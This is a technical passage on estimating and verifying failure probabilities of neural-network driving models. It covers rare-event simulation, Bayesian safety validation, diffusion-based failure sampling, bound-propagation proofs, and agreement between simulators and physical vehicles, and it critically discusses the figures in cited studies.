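In the low-sun example, low sun and a tight bend occur together in 0.18% of driving, and the model fails in 36 of the 64 grid cells that meet both conditions. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 drives, with 500 spread evenly across those 64 cells and 500 drawn from ordinary driving elsewhere.

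| Conditions | Share of driving | Share of tests | Weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a tight bend | 0.18% | 50% | 0.0036 | 281 |
| Everything else | 99.82% | 50% | 1.9964 | 0 |

The estimate is 281 × 0.0036/1,000, or 0.10%, with a relative standard error of about 5%. Plain sampling would produce about one failure in 1,000 drives and need roughly 386,000 drives to be as precise.

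The gain depends entirely on choosing q well. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that the ideal q produces only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight then equals P, so a single test would give the exact answer. But writing down this q requires already knowing P, so practical methods try to approach it in steps.

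### Severity as a ladder

When failures are very rare, the first batch of tests probably contains none. It does contain drives that came closer to failure than others, because a regression model's output leads to a continuous severity, such as the largest cross-track error. The cross-entropy method uses these drives to improve q:

1. Draw tests from the current q, which starts out equal to p, and simulate them.
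2. Set an interim threshold that only the worst few percent of the drives exceed. Once enough drives really fail, use the true failure threshold instead.
3. Weight the drives beyond the threshold by p/q, and adjust q so that it produces more drives like them.
4. Repeat until q often produces failures, then draw a final sample from it and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

Splitting also climbs through interim thresholds, but doesn't need a formula for q. It writes the failure probability as a product:

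$$P(g>t)=P(g>t_1)\,P(g>t_2\mid g>t_1)\cdots P(g>t\mid g>t_{m-1}).$$

The tester keeps the drives that exceed the first threshold, copies them, and changes each copy slightly. The tester accepts a change only if the drive still exceeds the threshold, and accepts changes towards less common conditions less often, so that the copies follow p. The share of the resulting drives that exceeds the second threshold estimates the second factor. The tester repeats these steps for each later threshold.

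If P is one in a million and each threshold keeps one drive in ten, P is the product of six factors of 0.1. If the drives were independent, 5,400 at each level would give a relative standard error of 10%, so the total would be 32,400 drives instead of 100 million. In practice, splitting needs more drives, because copies of the same drive resemble one another. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) write in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that methods of this type struggle when there are many parameters.

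Like a guided search, neither method helps if the severity stays flat until the car suddenly fails.

### Results for an end-to-end driving model

O'Kelly and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method on an end-to-end model based on NVIDIA's 2016 network, with laser measurements as an additional input. The model drove among five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California. To obtain p, they trained networks to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic and put a probability distribution over the networks' parameters. These parameters and the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds had about 500 dimensions in total.

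Their severity measure was time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they carried on as they were. A drive counted as dangerous if this fell below a fraction of a second. The method learned to box the tested car in and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced up to 18 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling. The estimates below, each from 50,000 drives, are in dangerous drives per 100,000, with standard errors:

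| Time to collision below | Cross-entropy method | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The numbers don't clearly support O'Kelly and colleagues' view that the cross-entropy estimates are better calibrated. All four are lower than those from plain sampling, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons use the same drives, so they aren't independent evidence. However, a similar gap appeared when the group tested a second model, which drove without a camera, and compared the method with plain sampling of 1.3 million drives. At one threshold, the cross-entropy method gave 108 ± 10 dangerous drives per 100,000 and plain sampling gave 133 ± 3.

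This may be because the learned q concentrated on certain kinds of danger and rarely produced others. The comparison also omits the drives used to learn q, which numbered another 20,000 for the camera-based model.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

The cross-entropy method needs a continuous severity, but some tests give only a pass or a fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, handle such tests with a surrogate model, here a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from nearby tests and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round has three steps:

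1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far. It gives every point in the parameter domain a predicted probability of failure.
2. Choose three new tests. One explores a point where the surrogate is uncertain, one refines the predicted failure boundary, and one is a random draw from p inside the predicted failure region. The first two favour common conditions in early rounds, and this preference fades.
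3. Run the three tests on the real system and return to step 1.

When the rounds are over, the method lays a fine grid over the domain and adds up the probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure:

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat I(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where Î is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. Since the surrogate is cheap, the grid can have 250,000 points. If the same test can both pass and fail, the method weights the real results instead.

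Moss and colleagues applied this method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft approaches. The task was detection rather than steering, and the tests varied only two parameters, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. After 999 tests, 571 of which were failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. The detector's true failure probability is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the error after 999 tests was below 1%.

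On a problem with two separate failure regions, the estimate was much less accurate without exploration. After 90 tests, it was off by 3.6% when the method used all three rules for choosing tests, by 25% without exploration, and by 94% with boundary refinement alone.

The estimate also depends on the surrogate being right near the boundary. In the low-sun example, a surrogate that places the boundary one degree of sun height too low misses 8 of the 36 failing cells. It is still correct on 99.6% of the 1,800 cells, but the estimated probability drops by 22%, from 0.101% to 0.079%. Moss and colleagues' results show the same effect on the problem with two regions. When they chose the tests by simpler plans, such as a regular grid, the surrogates were correct on roughly 99% of the domain, but the estimates were off by 17% to 27%.

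A tester can detect such errors by running more real drives on both sides of the predicted boundary, mostly in common conditions. With many parameters, the boundary can be wrong in far more places, and the fine grid is no longer practical.

### Sampling failures with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Delecki and colleagues trained one to generate disturbances, such as a sequence of sensor errors, that make a system fail. They aimed to produce different failures in the same proportions as they would really occur. As in the cross-entropy method, the threshold for severity rises over successive rounds of training. In each round, the network generates disturbances, a simulator measures how close each one brings the system to failure, and the network trains further on those beyond the current threshold.

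One of their tests shows why the number of failures alone is a poor measure of success. In this test, a simulated lunar lander misses its landing pad about once in 2 million attempts. A reinforcement-learning method designed to find likely failures caused a failure in 91% of its attempts, but these resembled only 3% of the true failures. The diffusion model's attempts failed less often, at 67%, but covered 88% of the true failures. To find the true failures, Delecki and colleagues had to run 2 billion plain simulations, which would take 520 days on a single processor core.

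*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to different starting situations at a crossroads. An automated car received noisy measurements of another vehicle's position and speed. When both vehicles came from the same road, 707.2 million plain simulations produced 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. The cross-entropy method produced no collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples ended in one.

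Results were weaker in the other three situations. Between 0.5% and 1.6% of samples ended in a collision, and in one situation the cross-entropy method caused more collisions. Coverage of the true failures ranged from 43% to 90% across all four situations. Wang and colleagues chose the level of sensor noise to make collisions frequent enough to study, so their collision rates don't apply to a real car.

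Both studies estimate failure probabilities by plain sampling, not with the diffusion model. A tester could use the model as the proposal distribution q in importance sampling, but would need to know how likely the model was to generate each sample, which is harder to calculate than for a simple distribution. For now, these models are better for showing which kinds of failure are common than for measuring how common failures are overall.

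### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it for floods, and traffic researchers have applied it to near-misses. In its most common form, the tester picks a high severity threshold u and looks only at the drives that exceed it. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which they exceed it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

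$$P(g>u+y\mid g>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme values more likely, and a negative ξ means that severity has a maximum.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 simulated drives have a cross-track error above 0.4 metres, and the worst reaches 0.75 metres. The tester wants the probability of exceeding 1 metre, which never happened. Suppose σ is 0.06 metres. The answer for three values of ξ is then:

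| ξ | Estimated probability of exceeding 1 metre |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 in a million |
| 0.1 | 20 in a million |

With 200 drives above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so we can hardly distinguish between these answers from the data. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 in a million for the same 10,000 drives. Extreme value theory can give a much lower figure only if we assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

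That assumption requires large errors to arise in the same way as moderate ones, which may not be true of a driving model. The model may correct small drifts well but stop correcting once the car reaches positions absent from its training data. The drives must also be independent and come from the same mix of conditions. If failures happen mainly in fog and the 10,000 drives include very little fog, the tail describes clear weather. Near-misses must also lead to failures. In Giamattei and colleagues' left-turn experiment, the search brought the vehicles closer together without causing more collisions.

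### A failure region that no test visits

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is that it can miss an entire failure region and still give an estimate that looks precise. Suppose the model in the low-sun example also fails at tunnel exits, which make up 0.1% of its driving, and nobody suspects this. The true failure probability is now 0.20%. With the same 1,000 tests, there is a 61% chance that none includes a tunnel exit. In that case, the estimate is still 0.10%, half the true value, with a relative standard error of 5%.

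If one test happens to include a tunnel exit, its failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.30%. Such a large influence from a single test is a warning that q is missing something. If no test reaches the second region, the results give no such warning.

Reporting the known and unknown parts separately is more honest. In this example, about 500 tests followed ordinary driving outside the low-sun region, and none failed. By the rule of three, the failure probability there could be up to 0.6%. The tester can therefore report that the known region contributes about 0.1% and other regions could contribute up to another 0.6%. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to estimate the 0.1%, but it does not lower the 0.6% bound. Getting that bound below one in a million by random testing alone would take about 3 million drives without a failure.

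### If low sun is twice as common as assumed

Even a perfect map of the failure region gives the wrong probability if p is wrong. If low sun makes up 8% of driving in the low-sun example, instead of the assumed 4%, the failure probability rises from 0.10% to

$$0.08\times0.045\times\frac{36}{64}=0.20\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval from the 1,000 importance-sampling tests runs from about 0.09% to 0.11%, so it excludes the new value of 0.2%. The interval accounts only for random variation in drawing the tests, not for errors in p. The assumption that low sun and bends are independent matters just as much. If tight bends made up 9% of low-sun driving instead of 4.5%, the probability would double again, to 0.4%.

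The effect can be much larger when failures occur only in extreme conditions. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a detector failed at every angle above 5 degrees, its failure probability would be about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, it would be about 43 in 100,000, or 14 times as high. Moss and colleagues emphasise that their estimate depends largely on these assumptions, and recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights.

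If the original tests covered the relevant conditions well, the tester can correct p by recalculating the weights, without running new simulations. A team can also publish the failure rate inside the region, here 56%, separately from how often the region occurs, here 0.18% of driving. An operator with a different route, such as the mountain shuttle from the first section, can then work out its own failure probability. This works only if the shuttle's driving is spread over the region in the same way as in the original estimate. If its bends are mostly the sharpest ones, the 56% is too low as well.

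## Can a region be proved free of failures?

Developers can prove that a network's steering stays within a limit for every image in a precisely defined set. This rules out failures within the set that sampling can miss. By 2026, researchers had published such proofs for steering networks of about 100,000 units, much smaller than current planners. In the most relevant experiment, the calculation matched every simulated drive on a highway, but on a second road it missed two failures in the same conditions the car had driven in.

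### A bound worked out by hand

The usual method, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's values. The final range contains every steering output the network can produce from those inputs. If that whole range lies within the steering tolerance, none of those inputs can make the network exceed the tolerance.

Most of the networks in this section consist of ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Take an invented network with two units, whose only input s is the strength of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). Its output y is the change in steering angle, in degrees, that the fog causes:

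$$h_1=\max(0,\,s),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,s-0.5),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2 .$$

1. Since s lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁.
2. The sum s − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The largest y combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, and the smallest combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 0.5. So y lies between −1 and 1.

With a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, the computed range doesn't prove the network safe. Yet the true range is only 0 to 0.5, because y rises to 0.5 at half strength and falls back to 0 in full fog. The computed range is too wide because step 3 combines values that never occur together, since h₁ is 1 only in full fog, where h₂ is 0.5. It can't be too narrow, because every step keeps all the values that can occur.

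Cutting the input range into pieces and bounding each one separately makes the impossible combinations less extreme. The overall result is the range that contains the results for all the pieces:

| Pieces | Computed range of y | Proved within 0.84°? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| 2 | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 16 | −0.06 to 0.56 | Yes |

This network also shows why the whole range matters. A tester who checked only clear air and full fog would get y = 0 both times and miss the half-degree change in between.

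CROWN, a widely used version of the method, bounds each unit by two straight lines instead of two numbers. Here, h₂ never exceeds 0.5s, so y is at least s − 2 × 0.5s = 0, which is its true minimum. If the range is split at s = 0.5, both of CROWN's bounds are exact, because each unit follows a straight line within each piece.

The excess width builds up in deep networks. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues warn in *PRIMA* (2021) that it can grow exponentially with each layer if the method treats every unit separately. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), a study of a network developed by Audi, found that recording only each unit's minimum and maximum was often not enough for a meaningful proof.

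### Four steering networks on two roads

Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to four networks in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. Low sun here means that the terrain shades the road, not that there is glare. Larger networks take longer to bound, so the group trained a large network and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 units. The arterial networks needed larger images to drive well enough and had 50,944 and 101,888 units.

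At a series of positions along each road, the simulator rendered the same view in clear conditions and in the full-strength condition. The group then blended the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{cond}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

This replaces thousands of pixel values with a single number, s. The group divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and bounded how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They then averaged the deviations along the road and compared the result with the steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees. With four pieces instead of 16, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance.

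The strength could differ from one position to the next. The arterial had 133 positions, so even ten possible strengths at each would give 10^133 combinations, too many to drive one by one. The calculation covers them all in a few minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

Each network also drove three laps in each condition, always at full strength. The distances in the table are the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre, and the limit was 0.668 metres. "Proof" means that the computed bias stayed within tolerance for every combination of strengths.

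| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | In lane (0.40 m), proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| Highway, all conditions | In lane (0.11 m), proof | In lane (0.26 m), proof | In lane (0.16 m), proof |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| Arterial, all conditions | **In lane (0.59 m), no proof** | **In lane (0.30 m), no proof** | In lane (0.67 m), proof |

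The table omits clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition. All six highway results agree with the drives, but this isn't an independent test, because the group fitted T, the assumed duration of a steering error, using the same highway laps.

On the arterial, the two results in bold do not match the drives. Neither is strictly a false alarm, because Ghalan and colleagues found an actual pattern of fog or darkness strengths along the road that pushed the average to 1.18 or 1.21 times the tolerance. No lap contained such a pattern, because CARLA applies the same fog or darkness everywhere. Both patterns would also fall within the tolerance if T were 1.5 seconds instead of 1.85.

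The only proof for the arterial, which was for low sun, offers limited reassurance because the calculation measures only how much a condition changes the steering, and this model already strayed by 0.40 metres in clear conditions. The car used up all the room in its lane in low sun, but strayed less than half as far at night, where there was no proof.

### Failures between the test cases?

Ghalan and colleagues suggest that their method finds failures between the conditions that a test campaign covers. Their evidence comes from the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. At full strength, its average bias was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed both checks if tested only at full strength. The bias peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60. Ghalan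 and colleagues attribute the car's leaving its lane on every lap to these peaks.

But the car drove only at full strength, so the criterion missed two failures in conditions the car had driven in. It may have missed a third on the highway, where the clear-trained network also left its lane in low sun. The group found an excess there only by varying the strength along the road. For a safety check, missing a failure is worse than withholding a proof from a model that drives well.

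The peaks may still be real weaknesses, but nobody has driven at those strengths. The low-sun peak is more convincing because it would remain above the tolerance with T at 1.5 seconds, whereas the fog peak would disappear with T at 1.83. A convincing demonstration would need a model that stays in its lane in clear and full-strength conditions but leaves it at some strength in between. The study contains no such model. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test the predicted failures in closed loop.

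As noted earlier, the failures may have been missed because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, or because the images don't show what a drifting car would see. The average also gives little weight to a short, large error. The positions are 1.6 seconds of driving apart, nearly as long as T. An error of ten times the tolerance at one position could put the car out of its lane before the next, but it would add only 10/133, or about 0.08, to the average.

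Blending a clear image with a foggy one also leaves distant lane markings much easier to see than real fog of intermediate density would. In the standard formula, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 61% of the contrast at 10 metres and 14% at 40 metres. Fog of half that density would leave 78% and 37%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images would leave 80% and 57%.

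A network can react differently to generated images even when they look realistic. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to generate fog with this formula, and the images matched CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to CARLA's. Blended images therefore need to be checked too, by comparing the steering on a blend with the steering in fog rendered at an intermediate density.

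### How large a network can be

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) presented one of the first formal checks of an end-to-end steering network, using a tool called Neurify on a network with over 10,000 ReLU units. The check accepted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the original, a limit far too wide to show that a car stays in its lane.

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, report that Neurify took about 20,000 seconds to run a single check on a larger version of NVIDIA's steering network, with 82,669 units, and ended without an answer. They trained a copy with 8 layers instead of 13, which took 5,000 seconds to check even though it still had 74,045 units. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on depth as well as size. Ghalan and colleagues likewise found that, for the same number of units, deeper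 networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

Müller and colleagues bounded a driving network of more than 100,000 units within a few minutes. Their method bounds units in small groups, typically of three to five, so it tracks some of the dependencies that caused problems in the two-unit example. This network and the largest one in the CARLA experiment appear to be the largest steering networks with published proofs of this kind.

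*SDLV* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2021) tests a steering network with over a million parameters (connection weights, which usually outnumber the units), but its method is mainly a search for counterexamples. The search alters some of the 1,824 values in the network's first layer and checks whether the steering changes too much. It found a counterexample for 37 of 100 images when it could alter 50 values, for 52 with 150, and for 73 with 300. For the other 27 images, the search doesn't show whether larger combinations of changes would produce one.

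SDLV's criterion is also questionable. It counts a failure if the steering exceeds either of two error limits, or if the share of active units in the network differs at all from its value on the original image. Wu and colleagues justify the last rule by a correlation between this share and the steering angle, but the correlation is only −0.25. In one of their counterexamples, the steering angle changed by 2.34 degrees, from 2.57 to 0.23, although they consider an accident likely only when it changes by more than 6 degrees.

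Outside driving, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work on scaling another type of proof to models with a billion parameters. The design of these models limits how fast their output can change with the input. For end-to-end driving, Guan and colleagues describe formal verification as much less developed than benchmark testing.

### Proofs about the whole drive

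Closed-loop reachability analysis bounds the car's motion as well as the network's output. It starts with a set of positions and headings, bounds the images the camera could record from them, bounds the resulting steering, and calculates where the car could be a moment later. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets touches the lane edge, every drive from those starting points stays in its lane for the period covered.

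*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) also describes how to run the calculation backwards from the unsafe states to find all the starting states that could lead to them. These starting states form a failure region. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) approximates such regions using samples of the environment.

The excess width now builds up at every time step as well as in every layer, so the method has to cut the starting set very finely. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) verified one right-hand turn by a small racing car with a laser scanner. It cut the 0.2-metre starting interval into 8,000 pieces, each 0.000025 metres wide, and cut a piece further if verifying it took more than 24 hours.

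A camera is a further problem because no formula gives its image from the car's position. Researchers replace the camera with a network that generates images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a car that brakes for an obstacle. It divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and analyses up to 11.9 seconds of driving from each.

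With a grey-image generator from earlier research, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. This maps the failure region completely at the resolution of the grid, although a failing cell may also contain safe starting points. With colour images, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498 after 550 GPU-hours, which left 1,825 undecided.

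The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and the network that estimated distance from them was simple. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a larger network that used attention, a mechanism common in current driving models, they could prove only 10 cells in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 cells before. But the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so choosing a network that is easy to verify can mean accepting less accurate estimates.

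For steering, the nearest equivalent is taxiing an aircraft along a runway. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work that verified this task with images of 8 by 16 pixels. In all these camera examples, the guarantee applies to the generated images, and no proof connects those images to what a real camera would record.

### What a proof covers

Each proof in the CARLA experiment covers one trained network, one road, and blends of the captured views with one condition at a time. It guarantees only that the average change in steering stays within tolerance. It doesn't cover fog at night, a car that is already off-centre, or a delay before the wheels turn. The experiment also left out rain, because CARLA renders it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

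Retraining the network invalidates the proof, even if the training method stays the same. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more arterial networks in all four conditions, using two network sizes and eight random starting points, and none passed a stricter driving test.

The network may stay within the limit even when the method can't prove it, because the computed range may be too wide, as in the two-unit example with one or two pieces. Dividing the set into smaller pieces may then produce a proof, while finding an input that breaks the limit shows that the network fails.

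Where a valid closed-loop proof exists, it can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose one covered 90% of a car's driving. The tester could then run all n random drives in the other 10%, and if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure probability would be about

$$0.1\times\frac{3}{n}=\frac{0.3}{n}.$$

Lowering this bound to one in a million would take 300,000 drives instead of 3 million, but only if the proof holds for the real car and its camera. If it holds only for generated images, the tester still has to sample the other 90% of the driving.

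## Are failures found in simulation real?

Failures found in simulation are often real, but a pass in simulation is weak evidence that the real vehicle will pass. When researchers repeated simulated tests of a small image-driven rover on the physical machine, 58 of the 61 simulated failures recurred, but 28 of the 59 simulated passes failed. Results also differ between simulators, often near the failure boundary. A tester therefore has to confirm a failure region by testing inside and outside it, in more than one simulator and finally on a real vehicle.

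### Four ways to be misled

| Source of error | How it causes a false alarm | How it hides a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic images | Artificial textures make the model steer badly | The images lack glare, worn markings or dirt on the lens |
| Wrong vehicle dynamics | The simulated car responds more slowly than the real one | The simulated car grips better or responds faster |
| Impossible or irrelevant scenarios | The car fails on a road that nobody would build | They hide nothing directly, but they use up tests |
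| Random variation between runs | A test that rarely fails happens to fail | A test that often fails happens to pass |

Small differences between simulated and real vehicle dynamics can matter. Suppose the simulated car turns its wheels instantly, but the real one does so after a 0.2-second delay. Entering a bend with a 50-metre radius at 30 km/h, the real car travels 1.7 metres before it starts to turn and then points 1.9 degrees away from the lane direction. Unless the model corrects this, the car drifts sideways by 0.28 metres every second. A simulator without the delay would not show this problem.

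Random variation can cause many false alarms, because a search keeps only the tests that fail. If 1,000 tests each have a 5% chance of failing, running each test once produces about 50 failures. Only two or three of those would fail again on a second run.

Some searches use rules to exclude invalid tests. These rules reduce the number of impossible scenarios but do not affect the other three problems.

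### Real images against simulated ones

Ul Haq and colleagues tested whether steering models make similar errors on real and simulated images. They generated 100 random drives in PreScan, using only conditions that appear in the Udacity test recording. For 92 of the drives, they found a stretch of the recording where the correct steering angles were, on average, within 2.5 degrees of those in the simulated drive. They then compared each model's mean absolute error on the two sets of images.

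| Model | Pairs with errors within 2.5° of each other | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 95.6% | 0.7° |
| Chauffeur | 66.3% | 2.0° |
| Komanda | 96.7% | 0.6° |

Whenever Chauffeur's errors on real and simulated images differed by more than 2.5 degrees, the error was larger on the simulated images, so the simulator tends to cause false alarms for this model. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images. Turning the real images grey changed the models' steering by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, so colour wasn't the cause.

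They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, but the comparison is too lenient to support this. The 2.5-degree limit is about four times the steering tolerance calculated earlier for 30 km/h, and even the average differences for Autumn and Komanda are about as large as that tolerance. The comparison also ignores the direction of the error, so a model that steers 1 degree too far left on the real images and 1 degree too far right on the simulated ones counts as a perfect match.

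The comparison also doesn't validate closed-loop results. All the images show the road from a well-driven car, so they don't show whether the model recovers from drifting equally well in simulation and in reality. No vehicle moved in response to the model, so the comparison didn't test the simulator's physics. The matched drives were also all sunny, whereas the closed-loop drives, most of which ended in failure, included snow, rain and fog.

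### When simulators disagree

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often a failure in one simulator recurs in others. They tested three lane-keeping models: a version of NVIDIA's 2016 network, a vision transformer, and TCP, which also receives planned waypoints. The simulators were BeamNG, which models a deformable car body, and Udacity and Donkey, which treat the car as rigid. A drive failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre.

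Their method, MultiSim, is a genetic algorithm that runs every road in two simulators. It favours roads on which the cross-track errors are large and similar in both. To check the failures, the researchers reran a selection of them five times each in the third simulator, and a failure counted as confirmed only if the car failed every time. Failures found by searching in one simulator had to recur in both of the others.

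On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches were confirmed, compared with 70% for MultiSim. Much of this gain comes from the design of the check. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators, and the single-simulator failures had to recur in ten reruns, compared with five for MultiSim. A test that fails 90% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, but only a 35% chance of failing ten times. The fairer comparison is with DSS, an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results. For DSS, 65% of failures were confirmed.

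The averages hide large differences between networks and simulator pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of MultiSim's failures held up for the NVIDIA-type network, but only about 25% did for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% held up for the NVIDIA-type network and 80% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues think the best pair depends on whether a model is weaker in control or in perception.

They also suggest some causes of disagreement. The car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the other two, which may explain many failures that occurred only there. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the end of the road, perhaps because the test road simply stopped. We would learn little about driving on a real road from such a failure.

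Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a failure is real. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and could share a flaw. Conversely, if a real failure depended on a tyre effect that only BeamNG modelled correctly, MultiSim would discard it because the other simulator wouldn't reproduce it.

To save time, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and skipped those roads. In the maps they inspected, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing areas. This makes sense because a small difference in physics can change the result of a drive that only just passes. Skipping these roads helps a search for clear failures but removes the tests a developer needs to locate the failure boundary. Someone mapping a failure region should keep these roads and mark the area as uncertain.

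Repeated runs of the same test in a single simulator can also give different results. Sorokin and colleagues cite work by Amini and colleagues that found such variation to be common, with possible causes including the timing of messages between the driving system and the simulator. In a preliminary check, Sorokin and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of 16 roads. The cross-track error varied by less than 0.7 metres, which they call minimal. But in the 3.5-metre lane used earlier, the car has slightly less than 0.7 metres of room on each side.

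### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Running every test in two detailed simulators takes a lot of computation. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead paired a detailed simulator with a simpler one that gives the driving system the exact positions of obstacles and simplifies the car's motion. They tested Autoware Mini, a modular driving system, and FrenetiX, a path planner, neither of which is an end-to-end driving model.

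The low-compute and high-compute simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. These rates overstate their agreement on failures, because nearly all the matching results were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the 592 scenarios.

The paper says that the lightweight simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite, with roughly two to three false alarms for every missed failure. Those figures also give 62.3% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78.5% for FrenetiX, so the paper has probably swapped some labels. However the labels are interpreted, no more than about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

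SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios that both simulators have run, to predict whether they will agree on a new one. During a search, it runs a scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the slow one. Each search found an average of 156 failures that the slow simulator confirmed, compared with 74 for a search using the slow simulator alone. SimFusion used 31% fewer slow-simulator runs during the search, or 18% fewer counting the 592 runs that provided the training data.

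Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come from having a faster simulator at all, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the classifier. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than choosing between the simulators at random. By these figures, random choice would find about 36 failures per search on FrenetiX, compared with 16 for the slower simulator alone.

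The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator, and 20% of those for emergency braking and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed in the slower one. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding failures, but passes in the faster simulator don't show that the conditions outside a failure region are safe. The slower simulator may also be wrong, since nobody drove these scenarios in a real car.

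### From simulation to a physical rover

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, repeated simulated tests on a physical machine. A neural network steered a small rover around a taped track using camera images. They searched for patterns of noise that, when added to the images, changed the steering as much as possible. Each pattern had at most ten round patches and covered less than 10% of the pixels.

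They ran 600 patterns in the Gazebo simulator. For the physical test, they chose 30 that had made the simulated rover leave its track and 30 that hadn't. They compared two simulated runs of each pattern with one physical run, which gave 120 comparisons:

| | Physical rover failed | Physical rover passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated rover failed** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated rover passed** | 28 | 31 |

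The physical rover reproduced 95% of the 61 simulated failures. By comparison, predicting failure every time would have been right 72% of the time, because the physical rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns. The simulated passes were much less reliable, since 47% of them became failures on the physical rover. Each pattern was simulated twice and the total number of simulated failures was odd, so at least one pattern failed in one run and passed in the other.

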